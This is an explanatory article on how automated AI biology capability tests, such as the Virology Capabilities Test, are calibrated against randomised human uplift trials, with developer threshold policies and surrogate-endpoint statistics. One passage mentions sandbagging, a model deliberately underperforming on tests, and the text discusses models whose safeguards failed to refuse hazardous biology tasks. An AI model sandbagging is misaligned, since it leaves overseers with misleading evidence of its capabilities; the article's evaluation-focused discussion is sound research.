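# Calibrating automated AI capability tests against human uplift trials

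## What are automated capability tests and human uplift trials?

An automated capability test measures what an AI model can do on its own. The model answers questions or carries out a task on a computer, and a fixed procedure scores the result. A human uplift trial measures what people can do with the model's help. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, then compare how well the two groups perform. Developers and governments who worry about misuse want trial results because their concern is that a model could help someone do something they couldn't have done otherwise. However, they usually have only test scores. Calibration means using data to estimate how much a model with a given test score would help people, and how far off that estimate could be.

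Much of the evidence comes from biology, particularly virology, because the laboratory skills used to make vaccines could also help someone spread a disease.

### How the tests work

The simplest format is a question set with fixed answers. The model picks one option, or all that apply, and a program compares its picks with an answer key. Scoring takes almost no effort and gives the same result whoever does it. But someone has to write the options in advance, and seeing them gives the model a hint about the answer.

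Long-form tests have the model write its answer in free text, without the hint that a list of options gives. One such test is World-Class Biology, a set of 96 questions by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Graders check each answer against an expert's list of points it must include and errors it must avoid. The graders can be models too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which three language models voted on each answer. A score of 14% is enough to beat the average biologist with a PhD on this test, and Reflection AI's model, Beam, scored 37.9%.

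In an agent task, the model has to produce something that works. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave models a command line, a programming environment and biology software. In one task, the models had to write a script that would run a laboratory robot through a routine procedure, and a program checked the script in simulation against preset criteria. For comparison, the researchers hired biologists who could program and gave them up to five hours per task. On the robot task, the nine biologists whose attempts counted averaged 0.20 out of 1, while two of the models got a perfect score in all ten runs. Some of the biologists' mistakes were programming mistakes, so part of the gap reflects programming skill rather than knowledge of biology.

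### The Virology Capabilities Test

A single percentage score can leave out a lot about a test, as SecureBio's flagship Virology Capabilities Test shows. The test has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image, according to SecureBio's announcement, *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Each question describes a situation in the laboratory, and the test-taker must say what went wrong or what to do next. Virologists submitted more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. It also left out general molecular biology and a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

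In the usual format each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must mark all the true ones. Reflection AI gives the scoring rule as

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{S}_i = S_i]$$

where $S_i$ is the set of correct statements for question $i$, $\hat{S}_i$ is the set that the model chose, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they differ at all. There is no partial credit. Someone who judges nine statements correctly and slips on the tenth gets nothing.

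To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions from the fields they considered their strongest, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model when the test came out in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole set and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. A year later, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, and SecureBio found that it outperformed every expert who had taken the test. A revised version of the test has 279 questions, 107 of which need no image. On those 107, Reflection AI reports 21.1% for experts and 56.4% for the best model it compared.

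Virologists can judge most statements correctly and still score low on the test, because they must judge every statement in a question correctly to get it right. Suppose every question had seven statements, and a virologist judged each correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. She would get a whole question right with probability $0.8^7$, or about 21%, which is close to what the experts scored. A model that was right about 91% of the statements would score 52%, so an advantage of 11 points per statement becomes 31 points on the test. Real questions vary in length and people's errors cluster, so these figures are only an illustration, but they are a reason to be careful about treating a gap in scores as an equal gap in usefulness.

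The human baseline may also understate what virologists can do. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). SecureBio itself says that virologists would normally ask colleagues about problems like these. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, so a high score shows that a model is good at finding the expert consensus. That skill is useful in an adviser, but the score doesn't show whether a beginner could benefit from it, and SecureBio concedes that a person already needs some expertise to ask such detailed questions.

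### What an uplift trial consists of

A human uplift trial includes that person. The research organisation Active Site ran the largest such trial so far in a biology laboratory, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes its design in unusual detail.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Because they were novices, the trial provides little evidence about how much a model would help a trained biologist. All participants had the same four-hour introduction to using language models before they knew which group they would be in.

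An independent statistician then assigned them at random, 77 to work with models and 76 without. Random assignment lets the researchers attribute a difference in results to the models. If participants had chosen their own group, the keener or more technically able ones might have picked the AI group and done better even without the models' help.

The 76 people in the control arm could use the ordinary internet, including search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but the organisers blocked language models on their devices and on the network. The other group had the same access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally stop dangerous requests switched off. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped people who already had the internet. Comparing against a control arm with no internet would have made the same models look more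 helpful, but few people are interested in that comparison.

The last element is the outcome, the result that the researchers count. Before participants began, Hong and colleagues registered theirs as completing three core laboratory tasks within eight weeks. Staff mixed the samples from both groups before assessing them, so nobody scoring a sample knew whether its maker had used AI. The share of people who completed all three tasks did not differ significantly between the groups.

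Few studies are this elaborate. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies in biology, software, medicine and other fields, and the median study had 110 participants. They call the word "uplift" a misnomer because some of these studies find that AI does not improve performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the word to harmful tasks by bad actors, whereas OpenAI has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. For calibration, the relevant meaning is the change, whether positive, negative or zero, that access to a model causes in people's performance, compared with the resources they would otherwise have.

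### Difference and ratio

The two common measures of that change are a difference and a ratio. Suppose 2% of the control arm succeed at a task and 6% of the people with the model do. The difference is 4 percentage points. The uplift ratio, which is performance with the model divided by performance without it, is 3. "The model tripled the success rate" and "96 people in 100 would have got the same result without it" can both be fair descriptions of this trial, but they would give a minister quite different impressions.

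In Hong and colleagues' results for one task, growing cells, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The difference of 13.5 points is more than three times as large as in the invented case, but the ratio is smaller, at only about 1.25.

Estimating how many extra people would succeed requires the difference and a guess at how many would try. The ratio is useful for comparing tasks of different difficulty, but it becomes unstable when very few people in the control arm succeed. With 100 people in each arm, the invented rates correspond to two successes in the control arm and six in the treatment arm. If one of the two successful people in the control arm had failed, the ratio would have risen from 3 to 6, while the difference would have risen from 4 percentage points to 5.

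Some published figures are neither of these. Zhang and colleagues had novices answer questions from eight biology tests, with and without models, and their headline result is that models made the novices 4.16 times more accurate. This figure is an odds ratio, which is the odds of being right with models divided by the odds without them, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the plain uplift ratio is closer to 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test alone, the novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%. The comparison of novices with and without models on that test is based on ten people, who alternated between the two conditions instead of being randomly assigned to one.

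### Why the test stands in for the trial

The main reason is time. SecureBio had access to the pre-release GPT-5.5 for one week, from 2 to 9 April 2026, which was enough time to run four question sets, two groups of agent tasks and a test of refusals, and to hold about 22 hours of conversations between experts and the model. Because the questions stay the same, the results can also be compared with those of earlier models.

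A trial cannot be run that quickly. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, describes its preparation and staffing in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The team had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get approval from an ethics board and recruit 153 people before the eight weeks of laboratory work could begin. The trial took four people more than a year. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

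Righetti thinks people who can run a trial well are scarcer than money. He puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million. That is less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, but more than the roughly $0.4 million he estimates for the Virology Capabilities Test.

Righetti accepts that rerunning a test on a new model costs very little, whereas a trial needs participants each time, but thinks people overrate this advantage. Much of the value of these tests lay in showing that models did worse than experts, and models have overtaken the experts on most of them within months. Spread over such a short useful life, the cost of a test becomes comparable to the cost of a trial. The argument is even stronger than he makes it for the Virology Capabilities Test, because Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat the median virologist on it, was released in February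 2024, more than a year before SecureBio announced the test.

The Virology Capabilities Test is still somewhat useful for comparing models, though its results no longer provide reassurance. A test is saturated when the best models all score so high that it can't tell them apart, and with top scores in the fifties, this test does not seem to have reached that point.

The test is therefore a proxy, an easier measurement used in place of the one that matters. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) calls performance on the Virology Capabilities Test "a reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability". Reflection AI is more guarded and says the test does not directly assess how much a model improves a user's experimental work. These statements are compatible, but whether the proxy is reasonable depends on what the score is used for.

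### Three uses of a score

A developer might use test scores only to rank models, assuming that people get more uplift from a model that scores higher. Under that assumption, o3's 43.8% and GPT-5.5's 52.0% imply that a novice would do better with GPT-5.5, but the developer can't infer how much better or whether either model is dangerous. Scores also can't rank models that have saturated a test. When Reflection AI ran one of the ABC-Bench tasks, three models succeeded on every attempt, so rerunning that task won't show which of them is most capable.

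A score might also show whether a model has passed a threshold of uplift that a company or government has decided to worry about. The score would then need to put models on the correct side of the threshold, but not to rank them all correctly. Comparing models with experts was a rough version of this. While models scored below the experts, companies could take that as a reason to rule out serious risk. But a score above the experts' doesn't establish serious risk, because a model that outscores virologists on a quiz, as o3 and GPT-5.5 both do, may or may not be much use to a beginner in a lab.

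The most ambitious use is to predict the size of the uplift. A score of 52%, for example, would correspond to a specific percentage-point rise in novices' success at a given task, with a stated margin of error. Fitting this prediction requires trial results for several models with different scores, on comparable tasks and with comparable people. The choice between difference and ratio matters here too, because a predicted threefold improvement could mean a rise from 2% to 6% or from 20% to 60%. Determining which requires measuring how people do without the model.

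## How do developers turn test scores into judgements about misuse risk?

Until 2025, developers mainly used biology scores to argue that their models were too weak to be dangerous. OpenAI looked back on that period in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy by which it decides what safeguards a model needs. Until then, the company wrote, its "models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy. The reasoning has three premises:

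1. The test covers skills that the dangerous task requires.
2. A model that scores below experts lacks those skills.
3. A model that lacks those skills can't give a novice much uplift.

If all three hold, a developer can rule out serious uplift from a model that scores below experts.

### Why a low score is better evidence than a high one

A test of one skill can show that a model won't get a novice through a task, provided the task can't be done without that skill. A British driving test starts with the candidate reading a number plate from 20 metres away. Anyone who can't read it fails immediately, but reading it doesn't prove that someone can drive. Likewise, if making a pathogen always involves fixing experiments that have gone wrong, a model that can't troubleshoot won't get a novice through the work, however much textbook biology it knows. A model that can troubleshoot may still not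 be enough, because the work requires many other skills.

A low score doesn't show that a model lacks a skill if the testers didn't see its best performance. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation, the effort to draw out that performance, as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find better prompts or tools. Refusals can also make a model look ignorant if graders mark them as wrong. OpenAI also worries about "sandbagging", where a model does worse in tests than it would in real use. It plans to respond by finding a testing method that overcomes the problem or by assuming a cautious upper bound on the score.

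The weakest step is inferring that a model gives little uplift because it lacks a skill, since an adviser can be worse than an expert and still help a beginner a great deal. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored about 5% without models, and experts scored about 22%. A model that scored 15% would be below expert level but would answer about three times as many questions correctly as the novices. The inference is much safer for a model that does badly on an easy test than for one that falls just short of the experts on a hard test.

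Inferring a large uplift from a high score requires much stronger assumptions. The test would have to cover everything needed for the task, and a novice would have to be able to get the knowledge out of the model and act on it.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% suspicion that a new model gives dangerous uplift. Suppose also that dangerous models beat the experts 95% of the time and harmless ones 60% of the time. If the model scores below the experts, then

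$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{low score})=\frac{0.2\times 0.05}{0.2\times 0.05+0.8\times 0.4}\approx 0.03$$

and the suspicion drops from 20% to 3%. If the model beats the experts, the same calculation raises the suspicion only to 28%. And if harmless models beat the experts as often as dangerous ones do, a high score doesn't change the estimate at all.

### What happened when models passed the experts

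By 2025 developers were close to that last case. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, collected results on public biology tests for the research institute Epoch AI. Models mostly scored below the expert baselines in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025. Of the three tests that developers used most, only the Virology Capabilities Test still left much room for higher scores. Anthropic had called that test saturated too, because its model beat the experts. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, since even the best score at the time, o3's, was below 50%.

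Two developers then reached opposite conclusions within weeks of each other. OpenAI's o3 had scored about twice the experts' average, but in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety document published with the models, OpenAI reported that neither model reached "High", the level at which its framework requires safeguards before release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 soon afterwards and activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", but did not claim that Opus 4 could provide this help.

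Ho and Berg consider o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4 and find the two companies' thresholds similar in meaning. The different outcomes may therefore be due more to how each company handled uncertainty than to the models. It's hard to be sure because nobody had published o4-mini's results on Anthropic's evaluations.

Anthropic's decision kept the rule-out argument, so a low score still allows a developer to release a model without extra protections. But if the score isn't low enough to rule out the risk, the developer now applies the protections, even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. OpenAI describes the same practice in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. It says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". It adds that some of its evaluations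 can only help to rule a threshold out, and that "passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached".

### The rules on thresholds

OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology in terms of uplift. A model meets the threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field.

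Before release, OpenAI first runs "scalable evaluations" on every model that its *Preparedness Framework* covers. These are automated capability tests of the model alone, which OpenAI describes as proxies. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability in question. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide that the model has reached the capability, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive".

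Deep dives rely on human work, including red-teaming (in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model), consultations with specialists, and laboratory studies by outside organisations. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, they should ensure that the automated tests are "measuring the right things". A human uplift trial would qualify as a deep dive, so the framework has a place for calibration.

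But if the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the advisory group may conclude that the model isn't High without a deep dive. The framework's rules on measuring capabilities don't specify how much uplift an indicative threshold corresponds to, or how a trial that found little uplift would change the threshold. The rules assume a close relationship between scores and uplift, since OpenAI tracks a risk in this way only if it can find evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".

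OpenAI may change these rules. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was now building. OpenAI's biology release in October still used the High level and the indicative thresholds.

In 2025, Anthropic relied more on human evidence. Ho and Berg counted ten biology evaluations for Claude Opus 4, three of which were uplift trials or red-teaming, compared with four for o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic also set explicit risk thresholds for individual evaluations. In one text-based trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model and some with only the internet. Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at an uplift ratio of 5.

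That line is in the right units, but it may have been impossible to cross. Ho and Berg point out that the internet-only group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the ratio can't exceed 4, whatever the model does. Anthropic did not publish the range. It also gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which Ho and Berg could only guess was the difference between the two groups divided by the score with the model. Writing $C$ for the control score and $U$ for the score with the model, a fivefold improvement gives

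$$\frac{U-C}{U}=\frac{5C-C}{5C}=0.8$$

at any baseline, so the two figures fit together but don't reveal where the line came from. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* presents the trial as showing meaningful help that fell below the level of significant risk. If the scale did stop at 100%, falling below that level is no reassurance.

Anthropic did not convert between automated scores and uplift either. It wrote in the Opus 4 system card that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. It was then working under an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has since reached version 3.

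Automated tests made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biology evaluations for Gemini 2.5 Pro by Ho and Berg's count, compared with 50% at OpenAI and 40% at Anthropic. The numbers in an early version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework determined how often to test, which was each time a model's effective computing power had grown sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Ho and Berg found no clear risk thresholds for individual evaluations at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta. They also report no formula linking automated scores to uplift from any of the eight companies they examined.

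### How OpenAI classified GPT-Rosalind-6

OpenAI now publishes at least some of its indicative thresholds, and it used one in its release of GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists and drug developers, on 30 October 2026. The model has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, but it refuses fewer questions on topics that could serve either research or harm.

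Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives the scores on a test of biorisk knowledge that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. The researchers took the model's most frequent answer from 32 attempts at each question:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score, refusals not counted as correct | 63.3% | 78.3% |
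| Score, refusals counted as correct | not given | 85.0% |

The indicative threshold for High on this test is 80%, so GPT-Rosalind-6 falls below it on one score and above it on the other. OpenAI used the higher score, reasoning that safety training may hide a model's knowledge. That is the right choice for a rule-out argument because the two models have identical weights. The 15-point gap between them mostly reflects which questions each will answer, and someone who got around the refusals would have much the same knowledge to draw on with either model.

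With refusals counted this way, GPT-Rosalind-6 exceeded the High threshold on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept it at High. The biology section of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers eight evaluations, including question sets on laboratory protocols and virology and several tests of biological prediction, but lists no human uplift trial. OpenAI based the decision on the automated scores, although they only had to confirm an existing classification. *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the card for the previous version, had also reported scores that met OpenAI's threshold for High.

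Because of this classification, organisations need OpenAI's approval to use the model, and they must have a qualified person review its results before acting on them in experiments. OpenAI acknowledges that the tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine the model's ability to cause biological harm.

Once a model is High, the remaining question is whether it is Critical, the level above. In biology, a Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could take a biological threat through the whole engineering process without human intervention. Comparing a model's scores with experts' scores is much less useful for judging whether it could help experts than it was for novices. Models already beat experts on the question sets, so those results can't rule out the possibility that experts would benefit. Some of OpenAI's newer tests concern research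 at this level. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one, which OpenAI calls exploratory, that has a model predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.

### What outside assessors add

SecureBio's assessments include expert questioning of the model, which the Rosalind classification didn't rely on. Three biologists questioned GPT-5.5 and found that it tended to discuss dangerous topics in general terms while withholding practical details. SecureBio concluded that this "likely limits uplift for novice actors" but might still help experienced ones plan. This conclusion is expert opinion, formed without observing any novices using the model.

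The automated results for GPT-5.5 were of little help in judging how much more dangerous it was than earlier models. SecureBio placed it at the 100th percentile of experts on all four of its question sets. Its raw scores included 56.2% on the molecular biology set and 64.7% on the set about dangerous human pathogens. Earlier OpenAI models had already reached the 100th percentile on every set except the Virology Capabilities Test, so the comparison with experts could not show any improvement over them on those sets, even though raw scores still had plenty of room to rise.

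SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biological capabilities. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The finding with the clearest effect was about safeguards. An early variant without OpenAI's external filters rarely refused one of the hazardous tasks, although the versions with full safeguards always refused it. After SecureBio reported the low refusal rate, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every time.

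Refusal is easier to act on than uplift, because a developer can see whether a model has refused and retrain it if it hasn't. But a refusal rate only measures how often the model withholds help. A developer still needs to know how useful the help would be to someone who got past the safeguards.

### Epoch AI's critique and the case for precaution

Ho and Berg concluded that this evidence did not strongly support the claim that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Part of their objection is that the tests differ from what an attacker would have to do. In one common question set, the model has to find errors that the test's makers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Another is more like a science quiz. They think better of the Virology Capabilities Test but remain sceptical of inferring uplift from any multiple-choice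 test.

They also object to secrecy. Companies have good reason to withhold dangerous details, but some also left out harmless ones, such as the range of possible scores or whether the red-teamers were experts. Outsiders have to trust that such results are sound, even though the companies have an incentive to find little risk. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no biorisk results.

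Sceptics argue that the real obstacles to misuse are hands-on skill, which people acquire through practice, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Text-based tests barely measure either. Ho and Berg accept much of this argument but think it may be overstated, because expert virologists don't seem to rank hands-on skill above the other obstacles and quite a few people already have access to laboratories. They wanted physical trials to help settle the matter, and one, the Active Site trial, has since taken place. Physical trials can also mislead. A trial that provides a ready-made laboratory may overstate the risk by removing an obstacle that an attacker would face, while a short one may understate what a determined person could do with more time.

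Despite all this, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating its stronger protections, because the tests made serious risk plausible and nothing ruled it out. OpenAI makes a similar argument in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. It says its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" and can't definitively predict misuse, but considers the stakes high enough to act anyway.

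This reply is correct but incomplete. A developer can decide that some safeguards are worth having without knowing whether a model triples a novice's chances or raises them by a tenth. But it needs some idea of the size of the effect when safeguards have serious drawbacks, as they can. GPT-6 Astra refused nearly three in ten of the biorisk questions, and OpenAI later made a less restrictive version for approved laboratories. How far to loosen the restrictions, and for whom, depends on how much the extra answers would help someone who meant harm.

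Precaution can also misdirect effort. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* considers a test in which people succeed at high rates both with and without AI. That would be alarming, but safeguards on models probably wouldn't reduce the danger, because people could succeed without AI. Testing a model alone can't reveal this, since there is no control arm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) warns against requiring assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigour, and recommends studies with clear controls and realistic conditions.

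## What would show that a test score predicts uplift?

Drug trials that wait for patients to die or have a stroke can take many years, so researchers often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumour growth. They call the quick measurement a surrogate endpoint and the outcome that matters the true endpoint. A developer who runs a question set because a human trial would take too long is making much the same substitution, and medical researchers have spent decades working out what evidence would justify it.

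### The heart drugs that raised deaths

Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often beat prematurely. The US Food and Drug Administration approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed these beats. But nobody knew whether suppressing the beats kept patients alive, as the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) acknowledged. The researchers randomly gave either a drug or a placebo to patients whose premature beats the drugs could suppress. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 people on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991).

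The premature beats were a real warning sign, and the drugs did suppress them. But the drugs must also have harmed patients in some way that counting premature beats didn't detect. Similarly, training that raises a language model's score on virology questions might also make its answers terser and more technical, and so less useful to novices. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a developer who looks only at the score wouldn't notice if it did.

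### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice set a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). If researchers use the surrogate to test whether a treatment does anything at all, the answer must also be valid for the true endpoint. In practice this means that the surrogate has to capture everything the treatment does to the true endpoint:

$$f(T\mid S,Z)=f(T\mid S)$$

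Here $Z$ is the treatment a patient received, $S$ is the surrogate, $T$ is the true endpoint and $f$ is a probability distribution. Once doctors know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing the treatment should not help them predict the true endpoint. The CAST drugs can't have met this criterion, because they reduced premature beats without reducing deaths.

Applied to AI, the criterion requires that two models with the same score help people equally, even if one writes more clearly or is better at asking what the user has already tried. Probably no current test meets this standard.

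Few medical surrogates meet it either, and it is difficult to check. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) explain why in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. The obvious check is to adjust for the surrogate and see whether the treatment still has a significant effect on the true endpoint, but a non-significant result may only mean that the trial was too small. Other statisticians had suggested calculating the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains, but this figure came to 134% in a set of ovarian cancer trials, so it cannot be a true proportion. The checks also work best when the treatment clearly affects the true endpoint, which is when a surrogate is no longer needed.

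### Comparing effects across trials

Buyse and colleagues therefore asked how accurately the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the true endpoint. Their method needs many randomised trials. For each trial $i$, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, $\alpha_i$, and its effect on the true endpoint, $\beta_i$. Then they look at how the two vary together across trials. In the simplest version, the prediction for a new trial, where only the surrogate effect $\alpha_0$ is known, is

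$$\hat{\beta}_0=\bar{\beta}+\frac{d_{ab}}{d_{aa}}(\alpha_0-\bar{\alpha})$$

where $\bar{\alpha}$ and $\bar{\beta}$ are the average effects, $d_{aa}$ is the variance of the surrogate effects between trials and $d_{ab}$ is their covariance with the true effects. The quality of the surrogate is the trial-level $R^2$, the share of the variation in true effects that the surrogate effects account for. A value of 1 means perfect prediction.

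In the ovarian cancer data, the surrogate was the time until the disease got worse and the true endpoint was survival. Four trials were too few, so Buyse and colleagues treated the hospitals in the two largest as separate units, which gave them 50 units. The $R^2$ was about 0.94, which they considered good enough. For an eye disease, they tested whether a treatment's effect on eyesight after six months predicted its effect after a year. The $R^2$ was 0.69, and they concluded that the six-month measurement was not a reliable surrogate.

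Correlation across patients is easy to mistake for correlation across trials. After drug treatment for operable breast cancer, some patients have no detectable tumour left at surgery. Their risk of relapse or a similar event at any given time is 0.44 times that of other patients. But *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial-level $R^2$ of only 0.03 across 12 trials with almost 12,000 patients. Drugs that cleared more tumours did not reliably prevent more relapses. One explanation is that patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, whichever drug they take.

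Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a measure that is more useful than $R^2$ to a doctor deciding what to do with a particular result. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. "Predicts" here means that the whole prediction interval, the range likely to contain the result of a new trial, lies on the beneficial side of zero. In *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer*, this threshold depends heavily on the size of the new trial. A treatment would have to cut the rate of relapse or death by about 34% in a large trial, or about 54% in a small one, before doctors could expect a survival benefit.

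### Where the analogy fails

For AI, the test score corresponds to the effect on the surrogate endpoint, and uplift corresponds to the effect on the true endpoint. Each model provides one data point, its score paired with its uplift, no matter how many people take part in the trial.

Medical researchers can make up for a shortage of trials by splitting each one into smaller units, but this doesn't work for uplift trials. Buyse and colleagues could split trials by hospital because the effect on the surrogate differed from one hospital to the next. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival* says the method needs at least ten trials, but it had only two and divided them into 28 regional units. A model's test score, however, is the same at every site. Splitting an uplift trial into ten groups of participants therefore gives ten noisy estimates of uplift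 at a single score, which can't show how uplift changes with the score.

Medical researchers also measure the surrogate in both arms, so they can check whether it correlates with the true endpoint across individual patients. This check often gives them an early hint when a surrogate is useless. Uplift researchers can't do it, because participants don't have benchmark scores and the control arm has no model to test.

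One trial can test several models, each with its own group of participants, and compare them all with one control arm. This is better than running separate trials because every model is tested with the same participant pool, tasks and staff. However, any chance error in the control arm then affects every uplift estimate. If the control group happens to score 5 points lower than usual, every estimate will be 5 points too high, and the estimates can still fall neatly along a line when plotted against test scores.

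Drug companies want to show that a treatment has an effect, whereas AI developers often want to show that a model's uplift is below some dangerous level. The useful threshold is then the highest test score at which the whole prediction interval for uplift stays below that level.

### The regression and its prediction interval

Suppose researchers have tested $n$ models in comparable trials. The simplest way to relate uplift to score is a straight line:

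$$u_i=a+b\,x_i+e_i$$

- $x_i$ is the score of model $i$ on the automated test, in per cent.
- $u_i$ is its measured uplift, here the difference in percentage points between people with the model and the control arm.
- $a$ is the uplift the line gives for a model that scores zero.
- $b$ is the extra uplift that goes with each extra point of score.
- $e_i$ is the amount by which model $i$ misses the line, either because it really is more or less helpful than its score suggests or because of chance in the trial.

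From the data, researchers estimate the intercept $\hat{a}$, the slope $\hat{b}$ and the typical size of the misses:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_i-\hat{a}-\hat{b}x_i\right)^2}$$

For a new model with score $x_0$, the 95% prediction interval is

$$\hat{a}+\hat{b}x_0\;\pm\;t_{n-2}\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average score of the tested models and $t_{n-2}$ is a multiplier from the t-distribution, which is large when there are few models. Each term under the square root is a source of error. The 1 stands for the new model's own miss. The $1/n$ reflects uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term reflects uncertainty about its slope, and it grows as the new model's score moves away from the average. Testing more models shrinks the second and third terms and the multiplier, but never the 1.

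Judging how accurately a test score predicts uplift takes at least three models. One model is too few to fit a line, and a line fitted to two passes through both points exactly, leaving no errors from which to judge its accuracy. With three models, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7, which makes the interval so wide that it is almost useless.

### An invented example with five models

Suppose five models have each had a trial on the same task, with these results:

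| Model | Test score (%) | Measured uplift (points) | Uplift on the fitted line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 2.8 |
| B | 30 | 7 | 5.4 |
| C | 40 | 6 | 8.0 |
| D | 50 | 13 | 10.6 |
| E | 60 | 12 | 13.2 |

The fitted line is $u=-2.4+0.26x$, so ten extra points on the test are associated with 2.6 extra points of uplift. The $R^2$ is 0.82, which most people would call a strong relationship.

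Now a sixth model scores 55%. The line predicts an uplift of 11.9 points. The typical miss $s$ is 2.19 and the multiplier for five models is 3.18, so the interval is

$$11.9\pm 3.18\times 2.19\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{225}{1000}}\approx 11.9\pm 8.3$$

or about 4 to 20 points. The developer can be fairly confident that the model helps people, but not whether it helps a little or a lot.

If a government has decided that 10 points of uplift is dangerous, the five trials can't establish whether a model reaches that level at any score they cover. The whole interval is below 10 points only for scores under about 7%, and even a perfect score doesn't put the whole interval above 10. Showing that there is any uplift at all is easier and takes a score of about 39%, which is the surrogate threshold effect in this example.

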